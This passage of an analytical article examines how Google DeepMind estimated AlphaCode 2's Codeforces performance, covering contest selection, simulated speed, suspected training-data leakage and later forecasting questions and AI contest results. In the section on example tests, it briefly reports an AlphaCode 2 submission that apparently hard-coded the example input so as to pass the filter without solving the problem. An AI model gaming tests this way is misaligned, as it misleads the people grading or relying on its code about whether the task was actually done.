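They do make the title hard to explain. Among active users, the 85th percentile is a rating of about 1600, the bottom of the Expert band, and the boundary between Expert and Candidate Master is at the 94th percentile. The 85% and the title could both be right if the entrants were much stronger than active users in general. Higher-rated users do compete more often, but almost all of these contests were in Division 2, which are rated only for users below 2100. Chilli also took his ratings from the contest standings, so they already reflect who entered.

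Averaging may account for part of the gap. One commenter suggested using the median of the contest ratings instead, and apparently found it to be 1778. The mean is lower because of a few bad contests, such as the one at 1104. A rating of 1778 would be at about the 92nd percentile of users, but still more than 100 points short of Candidate Master.

Eleven contests are also too few to estimate a rating precisely. Single-contest results ranged at least from 1104 to 2196. If their standard deviation was about 350 points, which is a guess based on that range, the 95% confidence interval for the mean would run from roughly 1395 to 1865. That interval includes most of the Specialist and Expert rating ranges but excludes 1900.

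### The choice of contests

Chilli found that 11 of the contests were from Division 2 and one was combined, a less even mix than Google DeepMind's description, Division 2 "or the harder division '1+2'", might suggest. This makes the entrant percentile higher than it would have been with more combined contests, which have a stronger field. It should affect the rating less, since a rating accounts for the strength of the other entrants, but Zheng and colleagues found that a model's estimated rating could change greatly from one division to another.

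Chilli also wondered why the contests were so old. The team ran its tests in October and November, but the latest contest it used was from June. Problems and solutions from older contests have had more time to spread online, so if the contests' age had any effect, it raised the result through data leakage.

He also pointed out that the contests were not consecutive, since the team had used 1841 and 1845 but not 1844. This is weak evidence of cherry-picking, because contest numbers do not always follow the calendar and the team used only contests with more than 8,000 entrants. Leaving out contests would inflate the estimate only if the team dropped them after seeing poor results, and as far as he could tell, the team had not tested the system extensively on any others.

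*Educational Codeforces Round 146* (contest 1814), one of the 12, was a poor choice for a different reason. awoo (2023) had announced it as a rated contest for users below 2100, but entrants complained of a long server failure during the contest, and the organisers decided that it would not count toward anyone's rating. Chilli says this happened about halfway through and that many people undoubtedly stopped competing. Their unfinished results would have been easier for AlphaCode 2 to beat. The effect on the overall estimate is probably small, because even a 12-point rise in one contest's percentile would add only one point to a simple average of 12 contests.

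The same contest used the university-style rules, as did the one in which Chilli counted 118 penalty minutes. At least two of the 12 contests therefore lacked the single score that Google DeepMind's method requires, and the company did not describe how it converted the results.

### Speed and example tests

Chilli calculated a rating of 2196 for AlphaCode 2 in Codeforces Round 880, far above its average. But everyone ranked below it, down to a rating of about 1640, had solved the same problems, so its lead over them came from its simulated speed. If it had finished in the middle of that group, at about 1920, its average over the 11 contests would be 25 points lower. At the bottom of the group, it would be about 50 points lower, at 1580, in the Specialist band.

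That is the effect of one contest, and Chilli says the system "generally" gained quite a bit from solving easy problems fast. Counting speed is reasonable because human entrants get credit for it too, but the system's speed was based on an assumption about hardware. Chilli considered the advantage fair in some sense, and also calculated ratings as if the system had submitted everything at the start.

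He was more concerned about the example tests. AlphaCode 2 submitted many wrong programs that had all passed the examples, and he expected it to do much worse on problems whose examples were less informative. No run solved problem 1834C, for instance, even though its rating is only 1200 and the accounts tried it many times. He guesses that the examples were too weak to filter out the bad programs. Another user found a submission that seemed to contain special code for the example input, which would help a program pass the filter without helping it solve the problem.

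The human entrants had the same examples, so AlphaCode 2's reliance on them does not bias the estimate for these 12 contests. But that reliance makes the result less likely to carry over to contests with weaker examples. Chilli says weak examples are common among harder problems and "constructive" problems, which ask for any object that meets some conditions.

### Problem 1810G

The system also solved one problem that looked far too hard for it, problem G of CodeTON Round 4 (*The Maximum Prefix*), which Google DeepMind had featured in its launch video. It is rated about 3200, and only 21 people reportedly solved it during the contest. Chilli found that the next-hardest problems AlphaCode 2 solved were rated 2200, 2100, 1800 and 1700, and the rest were rated 1600 or lower. If the Elo formula applied to problems as it does to opponents, someone rated 1650 would have about one chance in 7,500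 of solving a problem rated 3200.

In the problem, entry i of a random list is +1 with probability pᵢ and −1 otherwise. The list's running totals start at zero, and a highest total of m earns a given score h(m). The program must find the expected score for the first k entries, for every k from 1 to n, where n can be as large as 5,000.

A short solution builds the list backwards. If the highest total of a list is m, then putting a new entry a in front of it changes the highest total to m + a, or to zero if that is negative. Let f(i, m) be the expected final score when the highest total so far is m and there are i entries still to put in front. Then

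f(0, m) = h(m)

f(i, m) = pᵢ f(i − 1, m + 1) + (1 − pᵢ) f(i − 1, max(m − 1, 0))

and the answer for each k is f(k, 0). Finding this rule is difficult, but the program that applies it needs only a few lines.

Critics on Codeforces suspected that AlphaCode 2 had seen the answer. The contest took place on 31 March 2023, and the official solution had been online for months. One user compared six accepted programs from an AlphaCode 2 account with six that people had written during the contest. The AlphaCode 2 programs had almost identical loops, with the same structure as the official solution, while the human programs had quite different ones. Another user noticed that some variable names and formatting also matched.

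Rémi Leblond, who led the AlphaCode 2 team, replied on X that the models had never seen any of the test problems, their solutions or their tutorials. He said the fine-tuning data had a cutoff "comfortably before the contest". He gave no cutoff date for the much larger body of text used in Gemini's initial training and said he could not reveal much about it. According to him, the team had searched that text for the problem, the solutions and the tutorial and found nothing, and had tried without success to get the model to recite the problem and the tutorial. He added that the model could not solve the problem before fine-tuning.

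He added that AlphaCode 2 was not especially good at this problem. The correct programs it generated were several orders of magnitude rarer than for problems in its training data. The accepted programs looked alike because the team had been debugging in public and had submitted many from one group. He suggested that the system found the answer on its first submission because the example test was thorough enough to reject almost every wrong program. In a separate reply on Codeforces, the team said that AlphaCode 2 solved nearly 100% of the problems it had trained on.

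The resemblance between the programs is weaker evidence than it first appears. Anyone who finds the backward rule is likely to write two nested loops around the same line, and some commenters pointed out that correct solutions to such a short problem are bound to look similar. But Leblond's explanation about debugging covers only the likeness among AlphaCode 2's own programs, not why they resembled the official solution or why none of the six human programs did.

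The gap in difficulty is not decisive either. Problem ratings measure what people find hard, and a system that writes a million programs can succeed with only a handful of correct ones if the example tests eliminate nearly all the others. This could explain both oddities in the results, since 1810G apparently had a strong example test and the much easier 1834C a weak one. This is still a hypothesis, because Google DeepMind did not publish the share of correct programs for each problem.

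The team's best evidence against a leak is that AlphaCode 2 solved nearly 100% of the problems it had trained on but 43% of those in the test. If all 77 test problems had been in the fine-tuning data, it should have solved far more of them. Brief exposure to a single tutorial during Gemini's original training is harder to rule out. Such exposure might not be enough for the model to recite the tutorial or solve the problem at once, but it might still make the right approach more likely after fine-tuning.

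Searching for matching text can miss leaked problems if the wording differs slightly, as Roberts, Thakur and colleagues note in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*. Following informal analyses by Horace He and others, they instead compared Codeforces problems released before and after GPT-4's training cutoff of September 2021. GPT-4 passed more tests on problems that appeared more often on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but only for problems released before the cutoff. This is strong evidence that GPT-4 had learned from published solutions, though a trend across many problems cannot show whether it had seen a solution to any particular one.

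A user also found that AlphaCode 2 had copied part of another person's template, in a version that first appeared in late September 2022. The training data must therefore extend to at least that date, which is still six months before the contest. The user found it suspicious that the system seemed to use the template on only one problem, the only one the template's owner had solved in that contest. But the template was old enough to be in legitimate training data.

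Widespread leakage seems unlikely, and for 1810G the evidence available outside the company is inconclusive. Discounting that problem would change the headline figure only modestly. The solve rate would fall from about 43% to 42%. Even if AlphaCode 2's rank in that contest dropped from the 99th percentile to the 50th, a plain average over 12 contests would fall by only about four percentile points. The average rating is more sensitive, since a drop of 1,000 points in one of 11 contests would lower it by 91.

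Google DeepMind could have avoided some of the suspicion by addressing leakage at the start. Li and colleagues devoted part of their paper to whether the original AlphaCode copied from its training data, but the AlphaCode 2 report does not discuss leakage.

### Why commenters asked for live contests

Many of those who replied on Codeforces asked for AlphaCode 2 to be entered in live contests. The problems in a live contest are new, so their official solutions cannot be in the training data. A live test would also replace the simulated clock with a real one, apply the normal penalties for wrong submissions and stop anyone from choosing the contests afterwards. The problems could still resemble older ones, though Codeforces relies on experienced testers to catch duplicates.

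One user asked for enough rated contests to give a narrow confidence interval. With the same assumed standard deviation of 350 points, reducing the margin of error to 100 points would take about 50 contests. At one contest a week, that would mean running the system for about a year, and its makers considered it too expensive to run at scale. Chilli also wanted a live evaluation, but acknowledged that the team might not be free to run one.

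An easier option is to use every suitable contest after the training cutoff. OpenAI came close to this in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. It tested on harder, Division 1 problems released after the cutoff and left out only one contest it had access to, because one problem was awkward to grade. The researchers also searched the training data for similar text as a second check. When OpenAI announced the first results in September 2024, a commenter on a post by sberens suggested trying the models in live contests to make sure they had not simply learned existing problems. Live tests have since become more common, and The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* that an OpenAI system had beaten all the finalists at a 2026 event.

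Benchmarks can also compare models with people more directly without entering the models in a contest. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collects 403 problems from 72 official contests in 14 informatics olympiads whose organisers publish the full hidden tests and the contestants' results. The researchers let each model write eight programs per problem, kept the best score, added up the points for each contest and found the share of contestants with a lower total. They also matched contestants to their Codeforces accounts, where possible, to estimate a rating for each model.

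LiveOIBench avoids much of the guesswork in AlphaCode 2's estimate, because anyone can rerun its tests and its ranking depends on points rather than an assumed submission time. It tests models on released olympiad problems, not in live contests. The researchers add new problems as they come out, but the collection goes back to 2023, so a recent model may have seen many of the older ones. Zou and colleagues looked for signs of this and found little connection between a problem's age and the models' performance.

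Their results also show how much a percentile depends on the people in the comparison. GPT-5, the best of the 34 models they tested, beat an average of 82% of olympiad contestants. Google DeepMind's estimate for AlphaCode 2 was slightly higher, at 85% of Codeforces entrants. But GPT-5's estimated Codeforces rating was 2414, nearly 800 points above the rating Chilli calculated for AlphaCode 2.

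## What forecasters had asked and what the result settled

No forecast question is known to have resolved because of AlphaCode 2. By December 2023, people had been forecasting AI's progress in competitive programming for more than two years. They did so mostly on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' probabilities, and Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Forecasters mainly asked when AI would win a contest or solve nearly every problem, and AlphaCode 2 did neither. Its result gave them new evidence on questions that were still open, and concern about AlphaCode's heavy use of computing power influenced at least one later question.

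### Winning a contest

Metaculus asked *In 2023 will AI win a programming competition?* as part of its *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest*. The 186 forecasters put the final probability at 1%, and the question resolved No. The blogger Scott Alexander judged every answer in the contest himself. A Yes on this question required a report from a major news outlet. A reader's comment on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, suggests that the wording also mentioned an "average big tech company employee", presumably to set a minimum standard for the human competitors.

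AlphaCode 2 came out more than three weeks before the end of 2023 and got some press coverage, but it had not won anything. Even in its two best contests, where it beat more than 99.5% of entrants, up to 39 people in a field of 8,000 could have finished ahead of it.

The final 1% is a poor guide to what people had expected, because the chance of an event within a given year shrinks as the year runs out. In mid-February 2023, the price on Manifold was about 42%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *2023 prediction evaluations*. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and forecasting, thought the chance was at least 50% and bet on Yes. After the year ended, he saw no sign that an AI had won and said he had clearly been wrong. He did not mention AlphaCode 2 as a possible exception.

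The following year's question, *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024), drew 489 forecasters. The forecast ended at 0.8%, and the question also resolved No. AlphaCode 2's test could not have counted because it took place before 2024 and produced no win.

Mowshowitz used AlphaCode 2 as evidence on this question in *2024 ACX predictions blind buy sell hold*, written in January 2024. He reasoned that AI could now reach the 85th percentile but was more than a year away from the 99.99th. In a field of 8,000, 1,200 people would rank above the 85th percentile and at most one above the 99.99th. He put the chance of a win at 10%, while Manifold's traders put it at 16%. He also counted human filtering of the AI's answers in its favour, although the 85th-percentile estimate involved no human help.

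In a Codeforces poll, silxi described AlphaCode 2 by title rather than percentile, as reportedly near Candidate Master level, and asked how soon AI would win a combined Division 1+2 contest or a gold medal at the IOI, the informatics olympiad for school students. A forecaster who accepted that description would have started about 270 points above the average rating of 1630 in the outside reconstruction.

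### Beating the best humans

Manifold's question *Will AI outcompete best humans in competitive programming* had looser rules. It asked whether DeepMind or anyone else would "provide evidence in 2024" that they could beat the best competitors. It was a copy of an earlier question about 2023, with only the year changed.

Neither version explicitly required a live contest. The description cited DeepMind's claim that the original AlphaCode was as good as a median competitor, which was based on simulated participation. So a simulated result might have been enough if it had been at the very top. Traders were unsure how literally to read the description. *Markets by dp* lists a separate market, last priced at 80%, on whether the 2023 question would resolve consistently with the claim about the median competitor.

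AlphaCode 2's rank was too low on any reading of what forecasters had asked. Google DeepMind wrote that "a lot more remains to be done" before AI systems could reliably match the best human coders.

The 2024 version stood at 7% that September. A later Manifold question, *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces*, lists 2727, for OpenAI's o3, as the highest rating reported for an AI by the end of the year, and 3985 as the human record. By the Elo formula, someone rated 2727 would finish ahead of the record holder about once in 1,400 contests, so No was the right answer for 2024 as well.

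### Solve rates and the number of attempts

The oldest of the main questions is Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level...* (2021), which counts only problems solved at the first attempt. It opened in June 2021, before DeepMind announced the original AlphaCode. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of its test problems with up to ten tries, so its first-try rate was at most 43%, well short of the 80% threshold.

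The question was still open in October 2025, when a listing beside RyanBeck's question showed a median date of May 2027. The median had been April 2027 in July, so it moved slightly later during a summer of record AI results. In October, forecasters put a quarter of the probability on dates before the end of September. Many of the 141 forecasters had probably not updated their answers recently.

AlphaCode 2's design better matches Manifold's question *When will a single model first achieve 10@k solve rate >= 90%*. "10@k" means that a system can generate any number of programs but submit at most ten per problem, which is how AlphaCode 2 worked. The problems must come from CodeContests, the dataset Li and colleagues built for the original AlphaCode.

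Google DeepMind published no CodeContests score for AlphaCode 2, and it solved 43% of a different set of problems, less than half the required rate. The question's title also specifies a single model, whereas AlphaCode 2 used a family of models. The question was still open in March 2026, but only nine people had traded on it, so its odds mean little.

### Gold at the informatics olympiad

The questions about IOI gold had the most detailed rules. Under Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, an AI had to perform as well as roughly the top twelfth of contestants at the most recent olympiad. It had to follow the same time limit and judging rules as humans, without internet access or having seen the problems before. Manifold tied the answer to a Metaculus question with the same criteria.

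AlphaCode 2 had no IOI result, so it could not qualify. Its ten attempts per problem would have been within the IOI limit of 50. Its speed would not have given it an advantage, because IOI scores don't depend on when solutions are submitted.

The limit of 50 did matter for a later system. According to an OpenAI statement that sberens quotes, the company's first reasoning model for programming contests scored 362.14 on the 2024 olympiad, above the gold threshold, when allowed 10,000 submissions per problem. Under the normal limit, it reached only the 49th percentile and narrowly missed a bronze medal, The Decoder reports.

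Manifold's version of the question with a deadline at the end of 2024 resolved No. Its version with a deadline at the end of 2025 resolved Yes in April 2025, after a commenter pointed out that o3 had reached gold level on the 2024 problems and that the Metaculus question had also resolved.

OpenAI published the o3 result in February 2025, months after the olympiad, so this question resolved on a test done after the event, which is also how Google DeepMind tested AlphaCode 2. Simulated participation counted as long as the contest was the latest one and the AI had not seen the problems. An AlphaCode 2 run on the 2023 olympiad could in principle have qualified if it had scored high enough.

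### Questions written afterwards

In November 2024 the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini published a questionnaire of about 30 questions in *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024). Participants give a probability for half of the questions and, for the other half, a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. Carlini promised to email them every January from 2026 to 2030 about how accurate their predictions were so far.

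For one question, forecasters predict what percentage of the other participants in a competitive programming contest the best AI will beat. AlphaCode 2's 85% is on the same scale, so a forecaster could reasonably have started from it. But that estimate was nearly a year old by then, and OpenAI had already reported that its system performed better than 93% of competitors.

In March 2026, traders on Manifold's versions of this question expected 91.5% by 2027 and 95.2% by 2030. Both look too low, because an OpenAI system had already outscored every team at a world final. This may be partly because the displayed number is an average over all possible answers, so it can reach 100% only if traders are certain, and they may have disagreed about which contests would count.

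Another later question, Manifold's *How good will AIs be*, is about the Codeforces rating an automated system will reach with at most $80 of computing per contest. Its author set the limit to prevent "inefficient and massive computations", and named AlphaCode as the example. AlphaCode 2 generated about 6.4 million programs per contest in its test, so $80 would have allowed roughly a thousandth of a cent for each.

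The question about a superhuman Codeforces rating used o3's rating of 2727 as its baseline. It would resolve Yes if an AI laboratory announced and verified a rating above 3985 by the end of 2025. In March 2026 Manifold's traders gave a 72% chance to a similar question with a deadline of June 2027, which suggests they did not think any AI had reached such a rating yet. Both questions require a Codeforces rating, so winning a contest on another site would not settle either.

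### Expectations and outcomes

Chilli (Horace He) ended his December 2023 reconstruction by calling AlphaCode 2 solid progress, but perhaps not enough for him to think that competitive programming would be "solved imminently". The table shows some of the main results since then, using figures from sberens, Manifold, The Decoder and Willison (2025).

| Date | OpenAI system | Result |
|---|---|---|
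| September 2024 | model based on o1 | Codeforces rating of 1807 in simulated contests |
| December 2024 | o3 | Codeforces rating of 2727 (2724 in OpenAI's later paper) |
| August 2025 | IOI system | gold level, behind only five of 330 human contestants |
| September 2025 | group of reasoning models | 12 of 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals for university teams |
| July 2026 | agent at the AtCoder World Tour Finals | first place, ahead of all the human finalists |

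He gave no date or probability, so nobody can score the remark properly. If "imminently" meant within a year, he was right, since the best human still led by more than 1,200 rating points at the end of 2024. If it meant within three years, he would have been wrong by most definitions of "solved".

At the ICPC World Finals, the best human team and GPT-5 each solved 11 problems, and an experimental OpenAI model solved the last and hardest on its ninth submission. A Google DeepMind system solved 10 under the same five-hour limit, starting ten minutes after the human teams. These systems solved new problems under a real time limit, as many Codeforces users had wanted AlphaCode 2 to do. The ninth submission shows that even a winning system may need several attempts, so the limit of ten submissions did not keep AlphaCode 2 from the top.

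The AtCoder finals have two divisions. In one, contestants solve problems with exact solutions, like those on Codeforces, and in the other they compete for the best score on an open-ended task. An OpenAI model came second in the open-ended division in 2025. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI's models were not good enough to enter the exact-solution division that year.

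In 2026 OpenAI won both. In the division with exact solutions, its system solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. It scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. This was an exhibition match alongside the official contest, but the system faced the same problems as the finalists and had no internet access. The result would have been strong evidence for a Yes on Manifold's question about the best humans if it had come before the end of 2024.

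Even people who followed the field closely in 2025 underestimated its speed. *I updated my timelines* reports its author's early 2025 estimate of how long an AI would take to reach a Codeforces rating of 4000, with a median of two and a half years and a 10% chance of it happening within nine months. OpenAI's ICPC result came about six months later, and the author considered it roughly equivalent to a rating of 4000, though the comparison is loose because the ICPC does not give Codeforces ratings. The author concluded that AI was improving faster than expected and that competitive programming needed less general intelligence than expected.

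The ratings in the table may also overstate how hard a problem the models can solve. A Codeforces blog post, *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, argues that a model could earn a rating of 2727 without solving problems anywhere near that difficulty. People usually solve problems at their own level late in a contest, when those problems are worth far fewer points. A model that solves easier problems within minutes keeps nearly all of their points. AlphaCode 2 had the same advantage in the reconstruction. The results at the ICPC and AtCoder finals are less open to this objection, because the systems solved every problem.

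### Why the sampling curve was a poor guide

Google DeepMind's report included a chart of AlphaCode 2's solve rate against the number of programs it generated, which was an obvious basis for a forecast. Each tenfold increase in programs added about 4.5 percentage points. At that pace, going from 43% with a million programs to 90% would take more than ten further tenfold increases, or nearly 30 quadrillion programs per problem. Generating that many at 900 a second, about the rate assumed in the simulated contests, would take roughly a million years. Someone who extended the curve would have concluded that AI was nowhere near solving almost every problem.

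The trouble is that the curve describes one fixed system. Suppose that a share p of the programs a model writes for some problem are correct. The chance that at least one of n programs is correct is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million, a million programs give a 63% chance that at least one is correct. If better training raises p to one in a thousand, a thousand programs give the same chance. On the chart, the curve would move three tenfold steps to the left, and no one could have predicted that shift by drawing more samples from the old model.

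The report already described one such shift in the curve, AlphaCode 2's 10,000-fold gain in sample efficiency over the original AlphaCode in less than two years. A forecaster who expected more shifts of that size would have done better than one who extended AlphaCode 2's curve.

Reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, moved it again. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model can also test a program and fix it before submitting, whereas AlphaCode 2 wrote each program without using earlier failures to improve later attempts.

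In an early comment on the Manifold market about IOI gold, a trader argued that AI had surpassed humans only in closed games, where it could generate unlimited training data by playing against itself, and that programming was different. The trader also expected the market to resolve No because GPT-4 had done no better than GPT-3.5 on Codeforces problems.

Contest programming turned out to be more like a game than the trader thought, because a computer can check an answer by running the tests. A commenter on *I updated my timelines* made this point in 2025 and added that many real-world tasks have no such check. Fast progress in programming contests is therefore weaker evidence about progress on tasks whose results are hard to grade.

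However, sampling and selection were still used. At the ICPC finals, OpenAI had two models generate solutions and used one of them to choose which to submit. Its AtCoder system combined a model with what The Decoder describes as a small harness for using more computing power during the contest. The system failed repeatedly on the two hardest problems and took about three hours to solve the first of them. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that six months earlier the company could not have solved most of the problems in that contest.
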